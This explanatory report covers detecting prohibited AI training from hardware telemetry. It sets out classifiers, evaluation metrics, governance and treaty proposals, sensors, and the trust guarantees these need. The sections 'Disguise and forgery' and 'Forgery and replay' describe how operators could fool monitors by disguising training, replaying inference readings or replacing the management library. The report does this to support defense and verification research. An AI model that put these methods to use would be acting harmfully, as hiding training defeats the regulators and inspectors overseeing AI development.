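# Classifying AI workloads from hardware telemetry to detect prohibited training

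## Training, inference and what a workload classifier does

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a computer is running without reading its code or data. It matters for AI governance because some proposed rules would forbid or cap the training of new AI models while leaving people free to use existing ones, and the same machines can do both. For example, one rack of servers in a data center might answer questions for a chatbot's users while an identical rack trains the chatbot's successor. The two racks look the same, but they differ in how their power draw changes from second to second, how full their memory is, and how much traffic runs between machines. These measurements, taken while a machine works, are its telemetry. A workload classifier is a procedure that turns telemetry into a label such as "training".

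Both racks hold accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The two racks may now hold different chips. In April 2026 Google announced one TPU for training and another for running finished models; Quartz (2026) reported that a single chip had handled both jobs in every earlier generation. But Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads". The type of chip is therefore a hint about what the buyer planned to run, but weak evidence of what the chip is running at any given time.

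### Inside a training step

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two of the simple units that make up a neural network. These units are arranged in layers. A chip runs the model in a forward pass, combining the input with the first layer's weights, passing the results to the second layer, and continuing until the last layer produces an output.

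Training adds two operations, which Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual for training language models on many GPUs, sets out in order. After the forward pass comes the backward pass. It starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers, calculating for every weight how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. That quantity is the weight's gradient. The calculation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chip has to store them (or compute them again) until the backward pass gets to them. Then comes the optimizer update, which uses the gradients to shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version,

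new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

A model with a single weight illustrates the training cycle. Suppose the model multiplies its input by its weight, and the weight is 3. The forward pass on an input of 2 gives 6. If the correct answer is 10, the squared error is 16. The backward pass gives a gradient of 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the optimizer update moves the weight to 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. The next forward pass on the same input gives 7.6, which is closer to 10. Inference runs only the forward pass, so it would output 6 and leave the weight at 3.

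Real training spreads this cycle over many chips and a lot of text. In the common arrangement where each chip works on its own share of the data, the chips have to pool their gradients before they change the weights (*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model). According to Hugging Face, recent language models usually process 4 to 60 million tokens per update (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chips often process this text in smaller portions and add up the gradients, so not every forward and backward pass ends in an update. A sensor that watches for a few seconds may therefore record many forward and backward passes but no optimizer update.

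### The kinds of AI work

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a model, and it uses very large amounts of varied data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Most proposed limits on training target this stage.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A less resource-intensive method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes them and trains small added matrices instead. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it could cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. The backward pass still runs through the frozen layers, but the optimizer updates only the added matrices, which makes LoRA harder to recognize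 as training from its weight updates.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. It consists of forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged. Because it has no backward pass or optimizer update, inference makes different demands on arithmetic, memory and communication than training does. Any method of telling the two apart from outside has to rely on those differences.

Reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training combines training and inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a person or a program scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make well-scored behavior more likely. The hardware runs inference to produce the rollouts, and only the weight adjustment involves a backward pass and an optimizer update. Rollouts and weight adjustments may run at different times or on different chips.

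This last case shows that "training" needs a definition before anyone can score a classifier. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, uses the word only for pretraining and classes fine-tuning and RL as "enhancement". Someone else might count all three as training, so the same label from two classifiers can cover different workloads.

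### What a classifier does and how to score it

A classifier can be as simple as a hand-written rule that flags any job keeping ten thousand accelerators near full load for a week. Heim and colleagues recommend considering everything from such thresholds to classifiers fitted to data. To build a fitted classifier, researchers run jobs of known type, record the telemetry and cut it into windows several seconds long. They then reduce each window to a handful of features, such as the average power, the size of its swings, and whether the swings repeat at a regular interval. A fitting procedure searches for combinations of features that separate the known types. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, both use a random forest, which is a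 large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features.

The vote yields a score as well as a label, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of training that the classifier labels as training (also called recall or sensitivity), and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted work that it wrongly labels as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set a high one because it does not want to accuse its own customers.

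Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, and it is the figure that headlines usually carry. It can mislead badly when training is rare. Take a data center with 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden training and the rest are permitted inference and scientific computing. The counts here are invented:

| | Labeled "training" | Labeled "not training" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95 | 5 | 100 |
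| Permitted work | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Among 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate raises 293 alarms, of which only 95 are real. An inspector who follows up every alarm will therefore find permitted work about two-thirds of the time. The classifier's accuracy is 98%, but labeling every job "not training" would be 99% accurate and detect no training.

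Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 32%. Some researchers combine precision and detection rate into one number, the F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The F1 score for the "training" label in the table is 0.48, a much better indication of the classifier's weakness than its accuracy. The "macro-averaged" F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

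The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what follows an alarm. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high in real use, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. In the invented data center, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 495 permitted jobs. It also matters whether the rate is measured per window or per job. If errors were independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per window would give a permitted job an 18% chance of at least one alarm in ten windows. Real errors cluster, because a job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. For the same reason, a disguise that hides training in one window may keep hiding it all week.

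These figures are meaningful only if they come from held-out cases, which are recordings that were not used to fit the classifier. Researchers usually use cross-validation. They divide the recordings into, say, five groups, fit the classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for testing. What the result means depends on how they form the groups. Neighboring windows from one run are nearly identical, so if one is used for fitting and the other for testing, the classifier can score well by memorizing. Rahman and Tajdari therefore keep all the windows of a run in the same group. Gargiulo and Kulp go further in their main test and hold out whole AI models, so the classifier is tested on models that were not used to fit it. Researchers can also hold out a type of chip or a method of evasion. For a verifier (whoever checks that the rules hold) with an inventive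 opponent, testing on an unseen method of evasion is probably the most informative.

### Three questions in one

To detect illegal training, a classifier would have to determine whether a workload is AI work, whether it is training, and whether a rule forbids that training.

Accelerators also run graphics, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, so a classifier cannot assume that every job is AI. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier first determines whether a job is AI work, then separates training from inference. Telemetry is directly relevant to both distinctions because both concern what the chip is physically doing.

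A single chip's readings usually can't show whether training is prohibited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip in a run a hundred times smaller could show much the same readings second by second, because the runs differ in how many chips they use and for how long. Heim and colleagues call measuring the total amount of work "compute accounting" and treat it as a separate task from classifying the kind of work. Compute accounting can also be used to show compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data center showing that it spent so many chip-hours on permitted jobs that too few remain for a violation. Both uses require attributing chip-hours to the correct jobs, and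 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists reliable classification against a compute threshold as an unsolved problem.

Rules about the content of training are even harder to check from telemetry. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI chips, lists properties that a rule might depend on, including the training data, the fraction of training done by RL, and the finished model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Shavit also observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A power reading probably could not distinguish a dataset of poems from a dataset of working cyberattacks, so a job correctly labeled "training" may still be legal.

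### Disguise and forgery

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator, whoever runs the monitored chips, is honest. Shavit instead assumes a "covert adversary" who will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Such an operator can alter the workload to disguise it or tamper with the telemetry readings.

Disguise changes how the work runs so that accurate sensor readings mislead the verifier. The operator might slow the chips down, break the optimizer update into small pieces, or run short bursts of training between long stretches of real inference. Disguise has a drawback for the operator, typically slower training.

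Forgery means falsifying the telemetry readings while leaving the hidden training unchanged. If the readings pass through software that the operator controls, the operator can use it to invent readings or replay ones recorded during an earlier permitted job.

Disguise and forgery require different defenses. A verifier can counter disguise by collecting examples of known tricks and fitting a better classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that this does not help against forgery, because even a better classifier would correctly label a replayed recording of inference as inference. The verifier instead needs readings that the operator cannot alter. Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected path from the chip's sensors to the monitoring software, and for signatures that expose substituted or replayed data. Gargiulo and Kulp would add a verifier-owned sensor clamped around the power cable.

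Which threat to worry about depends on who is cheating. In Rahman and Tajdari's scheme, a customer who rents chips from a cloud company controls only their own programs, so they can only disguise their work, while an owner of the hardware can also try forgery. A customer can also split one large run among several cloud companies, which Heim and colleagues compare to breaking up a bank transfer to stay below the reporting limit. This form of disguise hides the run's total size, even though each company may correctly label its own portion as training.

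## Who proposes workload reports, and for which rules

Proposals for workload reports differ mainly in who would report to whom. Cloud companies could classify their customers' jobs and send the results to a regulator. Owners of AI chips, including governments, could give evidence about their own machines to a regulator or a treaty body. Public computing centers could also publish telemetry without a rule requiring it. The classifier's role is different in each arrangement, and minor in some.

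### Cloud companies report on their customers

Heim and colleagues base their proposal on monitoring that cloud companies already have to do. In six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, they learned that providers often already collect readings such as power draw, traffic between machines and accelerator use to help maintain and improve the service. Collecting these readings doesn't involve opening a customer's code or data, which providers generally won't do without permission or a legal order.

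Billing records, which list the type of hardware and the hours of use, are nearly impossible for a customer to distort, but they mostly show the size of a job. Power and network readings show more about the kind of work, but a customer can alter them by disguising the job.

Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider might proceed. It first lists the few hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model (one near the limit of current capabilities) in reasonable time, and ignores customers who use anything else. It then records labeled jobs on those configurations, perhaps pooling data with competitors that offer similar machines, and sets thresholds or fits a classifier. When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. It later compares that answer with the classifier's label. If the two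 disagree, or if the classifier's confidence is low, someone investigates before anything goes to a regulator. This makes false alarms less of a problem, since most would end in a question to the customer.

Heim and colleagues judge this "likely feasible" for large-scale pretraining and inference, but their rating doesn't extend to fine-tuning or RL post-training. Ansari points out that the scheme also misses chips that a company runs on its own premises, because a provider's records don't cover them. Google trains models on its own TPUs, so under this arrangement it would be classifying its own workloads.

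### Chip owners report to a regulator or another state

Shavit covers that case with firmware that would occasionally save, on the chip, a copy of whatever part of a model's weights the chip holds in memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the saved weights with a training record that the owner must keep. A government could use the design to oversee its own companies, and states could use it to oversee each other. Shavit suggests using it to enforce reporting requirements for large training runs, bans or approval requirements for dangerous ones, and a duty to add safety training to a model that would otherwise pose a severe accident risk. The design does not depend on a workload classifier because the saved weights are themselves evidence of training.

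O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give classification a more definite role in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They propose that chips sign measurements with a secret key unique to each device, so that a regulator can check where a reading came from. The regulator could then receive a signed report of how much computing a chip did, or of what kind. Scher and Thiergart make a similar proposal, that a data center account for its chip-hours.

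Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take the hardest version of the problem, in which a state wants to hide a violation and chip designers, manufacturers, data-center operators and users may all be helping it. They split the verifier's task into four parts:

- confirming that declared work was what the operator said it was;
- confirming that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule demands;
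- confirming that known data centers did no large undeclared work;
- confirming that no hidden data centers exist.

The paper then describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts if states built it fully. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, namely taps that record network traffic and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

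Baker and colleagues list workload classification among 15 supplements, alongside satellite images and financial audits, not as one of the six, because its results are too coarse to settle any of the four parts completely. They have in mind rules that forbid particular kinds of development or deployment, for which the label "training" gives too little information. They still think classification could be valuable. They also describe a related, finer-grained method, in which the verifier calculates the power draw that the declared jobs should produce and looks for departures from it.

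The verifier in such a scheme could be the rival state or a third party. Baker and colleagues expect states to be more willing to trust a third party not to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

### Public clusters publish their own telemetry

An open observatory would not need a regulator. Publicly funded computing centers would publish telemetry from their own AI jobs, with each job labeled by what it was, and anyone could use the archive to build and attack classifiers. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, on which the Swiss AI Initiative develops an open model called Apertus. Because Apertus's weights and training data are already public, detailed telemetry from its training would reveal fewer secrets than telemetry from a commercial run.

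Labeled recordings at this scale would fill a gap in the research. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested classifiers on jobs they ran themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than a working data center has. The large AI companies could make such recordings on their own machines, but they have little reason to publish the labels.

The observatory would be almost useless as a check on anyone's conduct, though, because the centers that volunteer are the ones nobody suspects. A company could also cite its participation as a reason to refuse stricter monitoring. The observatory is best seen as research infrastructure for the other two arrangements.

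### What each kind of report tells the verifier

O'Gara and colleagues, following Heim and colleagues, distinguish three properties that a chip might report. They are roughly ordered by how much the operator would have to disclose, from least to most.

| Report | What the verifier learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | How many operations or chip-hours the work consumed | What the work was |
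| Workload classification | Whether the work was AI, and at what stage of a model's life | Which model, what data, and whether a rule allowed it |
| Detailed workload verification | Chosen facts about the model, data or tests | Whatever the operator did not have to prove |

Compute accounting can start by multiplying the number of chips a customer rented by their peak speed, the hours of use and an assumed fraction of peak. Heim and colleagues call the result the theoretical budget. A more exact figure comes from measurements, such as the chips' activity counters or the data moving in and out of their memory. Both methods give only a total, which may be the same whether a customer spends a month on one large training run, on twenty small ones or on a chatbot service.

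Workload classification divides that total among kinds of work. In O'Gara and colleagues' proposal, the readings can come from either chips or network switches. They expect operators to try to defeat classification by adding irrelevant computation as noise or by splitting a job across several data centers, and they list resistance to these methods as an open research question.

Detailed verification checks content, such as whether a dataset contained material useful for building weapons or whether a developer ran a required safety test. It relies on protected areas of a chip that can prove a chosen fact without exposing the underlying code or data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers could not yet perform detailed verification without looking directly at customers' code or data.

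A verifier doesn't have to go through the steps in order. No single job can use more computing than the customer used in total, so accounting alone can sometimes clear a customer.

### Which rules need a classifier

A classifier becomes useful when the permitted work on a set of chips is large enough to hide the forbidden work. A company with 1,000 H100s, an NVIDIA data-center chip, could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations by running them at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for a year. If the rule concerns training runs above 10^26 operations, the company cannot have broken it with those chips in that year, and nobody needs to know what the chips were doing. If the limit is 10^24, the same company could have broken the rule dozens of times, or could have spent the whole year answering users' questions.

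The clearest example of such a rule is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at 10^23 operations. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025, and the lower cap is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. Running existing models would remain legal.

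To make this enforceable, countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. This threshold is based on the limits, so that unmonitored clusters would be too slow to be worth using for a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

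Inside the declared facilities, monitoring starts with telling inference from training. The draft lists inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations by the operator, and rerunning of declared jobs. It sets no error rate for any of them. If these methods prove inadequate, the operator must switch the chips off, which is much easier to confirm than whether they are running inference or training.

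The low limits make the classifier's task harder because a forbidden run can be short. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a facility with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year. Further training that used 10^23 operations would take under three hours. Real training would probably be less efficient, especially RL post-training, but a verifier who samples one day a month would still miss most violations of this size. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the same facility for nearly four months.

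The cap on further training also raises the most awkward classification problem. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, and RL post-training consists partly of inference. A facility could declare that it was serving an old model to users while it was generating rollouts and training on them. For pretraining, the treaty offers the alternative of connecting the chips with cables too slow for training, rather than relying on detection. Scher and colleagues say this works with the algorithms of 2025, when training needed far more bandwidth than inference, but it may not keep working. Ansari cites startups that have pretrained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

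A deeper objection concerns the rule more than the classifier, because permitting inference makes sense only if inference is fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues based their draft on the judgment that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They write that if a model can do substantial AI research, a treaty would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. An AI system doing that research is performing inference, at least until it launches a training run. A classifier could correctly label its work as inference, and the verifier would still learn little about the danger.

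### Thresholds in law and the state of policy in late 2026

Existing laws are much less demanding than the draft treaty. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports from cloud companies with very large clusters, defined as those capable of over 10^20 operations per second and with network bandwidth over 100 gigabits per second. The US government rescinded the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10^26 figure to define a frontier model and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

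The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Ansari explains that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Training such a model is legal, but the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Each company counts the operations that determine whether it has crossed one of these thresholds. Ansari found that the EU and the US both relied on these self-reported figures and that neither had an independent technical way to check them. Workload classification could help find a developer that failed to report, particularly one whose chips also serve many users, but these laws do not require it. The rescinded order's special rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences would have needed detailed verification, since classifying a workload as "training"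 does not show whether the data is biological.

Political demand for better tools has grown. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from AI staff, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported on its release in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. The letter doesn't name a tool, so it doesn't endorse workload classification. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). If a slowdown restricted training but let companies keep selling access to existing models, a verifier would need to distinguish training from running existing models.

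Chip makers already sell or give away some of the tools that workload reports would need. NVIDIA's management software gives operators detailed information about a cluster's setup and the condition of its chips, and in December 2025 it announced an optional service for monitoring power, utilization and errors across a fleet of GPUs. These products are designed for the owner of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could require such software and rely on it, because tampering with it might take few resources.

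Location checks, which are often discussed alongside workload reports, would help to enforce export controls but can't show whether a chip is training a model. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

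### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari rates workload classification "currently deployable" where the operator cooperates and "near-term" where the operator tries to evade it.

Both ratings look somewhat generous. The first relies on a 95% accuracy figure from a collection of GPU recordings made at MIT. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but cites Heim and colleagues, who describe it as accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. That appears to be a different task from separating training from inference. The second rating, "near-term", was mostly a guess about how hard the problem would be, since Ansari acknowledges that nobody had systematically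 tested classifiers against deliberate evasion when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026. Rahman and Tajdari have since run such tests. Ansari also says that the ratings are one author's reading of the literature, not the result of a survey of experts.

Among related mechanisms, cloud companies' billing and usage records can be deployed now. So can coarse power monitoring, although Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone. Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip still requires research. So do the protected chip areas that detailed verification would use, at least for large clusters.

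Ansari places workload classification among the tools for domestic regulation, where a government has legal power over the companies it monitors. A treaty between rivals would depend more on counting operations on the chip and on proofs of how a model was trained. Ansari quotes an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Physical inspection is available today and suits a treaty well, but it takes a lot of labor, and inspectors who visit periodically can't monitor a data center continuously. Scher and colleagues would still begin with inspectors, giving them ongoing access to the chips while better instruments are developed.

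## The measurements available and who could falsify them

A verifier can take readings at several distances from the chip. Counters on the chip give detailed readings that are easy to collect, but these reach the verifier through software that the operator usually controls. The verifier can own a sensor on a cable or a building's power supply, but a single reading may combine the activity of thousands of chips. The table lists the measurements in order of distance from the chip, starting with the closest.

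| Measurement | What it measures | Usual sampling rate | Burden on the work | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML counters | Utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic to the server | Once a second | Negligible | Whoever administers the server |
| Data-center counters | Tensor-core activity, memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip traffic | Once a second, at most ten times | Low | Whoever administers the server |
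| Profiler counters | Arithmetic and memory traffic of each small program on the chip | Once per program profiled | Severe if continuous | Whoever runs the program |
| Current probe on a power cable | Current flowing into a chip or server | Often thousands of times a second or more | None | Whoever owns the probe |
| Network tap | Amount, timing and sometimes content of traffic on a cable | Continuous | Little or none | Whoever owns the tap |
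| Rack and building power | Total draw of many machines | Every few seconds to every 15 minutes | None | Usually the operator or the electricity company |

### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA chips report their basic readings through the NVIDIA Management Library, or NVML. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of these readings: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the chip and the rest of its server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them, and collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the workload.

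The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* defines "GPU utilization" as the percentage of time in which a kernel (a small program running on the GPU) was active. Despite its name, it does not measure the share of the chip's capacity in use. Utilization can stay high while the chip waits for other chips to catch up, so a chip at 100% may be doing very little arithmetic. Power draw is often a better guide to how much arithmetic the chip is doing.

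NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) provides more detailed measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists memory bandwidth, traffic over PCIe and NVLink (the faster link between chips), and the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. The Kempner reference also splits tensor-core activity by number format. This helps to distinguish AI from scientific simulation, which more often needs 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low and says that DCGM takes one reading a second by default and can take up to ten.

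*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit of a tenth of a second for a newer set of readings in NVML itself, and observed no interference with other measuring tools. Its case study collected one reading a minute from working machines over four weeks, so a verifier who wants ten readings a second would need far more data than some computing centers collect.

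Profilers can measure individual kernels. Programmers use NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, to find out why a kernel is slow, but profiling can be extremely slow. A GPU can collect only a limited number of hardware counters at once. If the user asks for more, the profiler reruns the kernel for each further group, restoring the memory it overwrote before each rerun. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* says that the counters themselves add very little overhead. Rerunning the kernel and restoring memory add more, as do some measurements that require extra instructions inside the kernel.

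WAVE (2026), which checks AI models by their profiler counters, is the usual example of how much profiling can slow a workload. Rahman and Tajdari report that it uses 24 counters to identify inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, and that the profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. They describe WAVE's task as separating families of inference, which is different from telling inference from training.

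WAVE's reported accuracy of 87 to 93% is best treated as a secondhand figure, because it does not appear in the guide to the published code, sept-usc's *Wave*. The guide describes a different task, checking whether a model is as large, or as small, as someone claims. To test a claimed minimum size, the program looks for a model below the minimum that could have produced the observed counters. If it finds one, the claim fails. A second test concerns a claimed maximum size and an operator who splits the model's layers into smaller multiplications to make it look smaller. The guide does not give the slowdown either, though a large one is plausible given how the profiler works. If a rule capped the size of models, the size check might be more useful to a verifier than the label.

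A verifier could reduce the slowdown by profiling only a sample of kernels. If profiling makes a kernel take 54 times as long, profiling one kernel in 10,000 adds about half a percent to the total time, ignoring setup. But the profiler inserts its own libraries into the program it measures, so an operator could probably tell when a check was under way and run only permitted workloads until it ended.

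Detailed counters may also become easier to collect. *Penrose* (2025) proposes gathering them from GPUs in everyday use with negligible interference. In its tests on eight language models, peak computing activity during prompt processing ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. Averages over a whole job hide this difference. In *ShadowScope* (2025), a verifier compares a kernel's counters and timing with a trusted reference from an earlier run. This suits declared work, where the verifier already knows what the kernel should look like.

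### Sensors outside the chip

A current probe clamps around a power cable and measures the magnetic field that the current produces. It doesn't rely on the server's software, and its sampling rate depends only on the probe and the recorder. It can therefore detect changes that come and go between two NVML readings, although a faster probe may also expose more about the model. A probe can measure a single GPU if it is on a cable that feeds only that GPU, but on the cable that feeds a server it measures the total for perhaps eight GPUs, the CPUs and the fans, after the server's power supply has smoothed out the quickest changes.

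A network tap copies or measures the traffic on a cable. Taps between servers can record the exchange of gradients during a large training run, and encryption doesn't hide how much data moves or when. These taps miss traffic that stays within a server, including NVLink traffic among its chips. Taps on the cables that leave the cluster record users' questions, the model's answers, incoming data, and any weights sent elsewhere.

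*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the passing data, a short string that almost certainly changes if the data does. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a protected facility, which checks it without revealing it. A gateway device is supposed to remove messages hidden in the timing or electrical form of signals, or in packet headers. The design needs no processor that both sides must trust. It aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, so the verifier might not need to classify that work. It covers only the tapped wires, so it doesn't cover data that somebody carries out of the building on a disk.

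Meters on racks and buildings give the coarsest readings. A rack meter may update every few seconds, and an electricity company often records one value every 15 minutes. If a building runs hundreds of jobs, its meter can't show which of them are training. But it does measure total electricity use well, and that total is hard for the building's operator to fake when someone else supplies the electricity.

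### Forgery and replay

An NVML power reading starts as a voltage at a sensor on the circuit board. Firmware, the low-level software on the device, converts the voltage into a number. The driver passes the number to the management library, a monitoring program reads it from the library, and a network carries it to the verifier. An operator who administers the server can falsify the reading at several of these points. The easiest way is probably to replace the library with one that returns values from a file. The monitoring program would then send the verifier false numbers even though the program itself was working correctly.

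NVIDIA's data-center chips offer little protection against falsified measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and that an operator with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

Inventing convincing readings takes some skill, because temperature has to lag behind power, clock speeds have to respond to heat, and everything needs realistic noise. An operator can avoid this problem by replaying a recording of real inference, but a verifier who keeps old readings might notice an exact repetition, since real noise doesn't repeat. To avoid repetition, the operator could run inference on one chip and send its live readings, slightly altered, under the names of ten others.

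A meter outside the chips can expose carelessly forged power readings. In an invented example, 1,000 chips are training at 650 watts each while the forged readings show inference at 400 watts each. A meter on the building would register 250 kilowatts more than the forged total. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison on a small scale, with unforged readings, by checking one desktop GPU's reported power against a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads. To pass such a check in a data center, the operator would have to forge the meter's readings too, replay a recording whose total power matches the meter, or claim that other equipment used the difference.

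Cloud customers who control only their own programs can't forge readings, but some customers rent whole machines and install the operating system themselves. If the monitoring program runs on that operating system, they can tamper with it much as the machine's owner could.

### Three guarantees for a trustworthy reading

Rahman and Tajdari state that their classifier results hold only if nobody has altered the counters. They name three guarantees that hardware would have to provide.

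The first is a tamper-resistant read path, meaning the monitoring program gets its values from a source the operator can't change. Proposed versions use a protected area at the edge of the chip's firmware, or a route through firmware that the machine has verified at startup. NVIDIA already signs its firmware, which makes it harder to replace, but this hasn't secured the path from the sensor to the monitoring program. Even a perfectly protected read path would deliver false readings if someone physically tampered with the sensor circuit. For example, some owners of gaming GPUs solder an extra resistor next to the power sensor so that the card underestimates its power draw and runs faster.

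The second guarantee is a signed channel with protection against replay. Signatures like those O'Gara and colleagues propose keep anyone from changing a reading on its way to the verifier. They don't stop replay by themselves, because last week's reading still has a valid signature. The verifier therefore sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in what it signs, so an old recording will contain the wrong nonce.

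The third is verified monitoring software. With secure boot, a machine checks each piece of software before running it, and attestation then gives an outsider signed evidence of what is running. The check must cover the classifier's fitted parameters and the code that computes its features. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels every workload as inference.

Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that hide a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine, supplies parts of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's GPUs have supported it since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Of the three guarantees, it does best on the third, because its attestation can identify approved software. It has some of the machinery for the second. It falls furthest short on the first. Monfared and colleagues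 credit it with "basic telemetry sealing" but say that it doesn't guarantee control of the firmware or an account of how the chip's resources were used. On this evidence, no current chip gives a verifier all three guarantees for a continuous stream of power and utilization readings.

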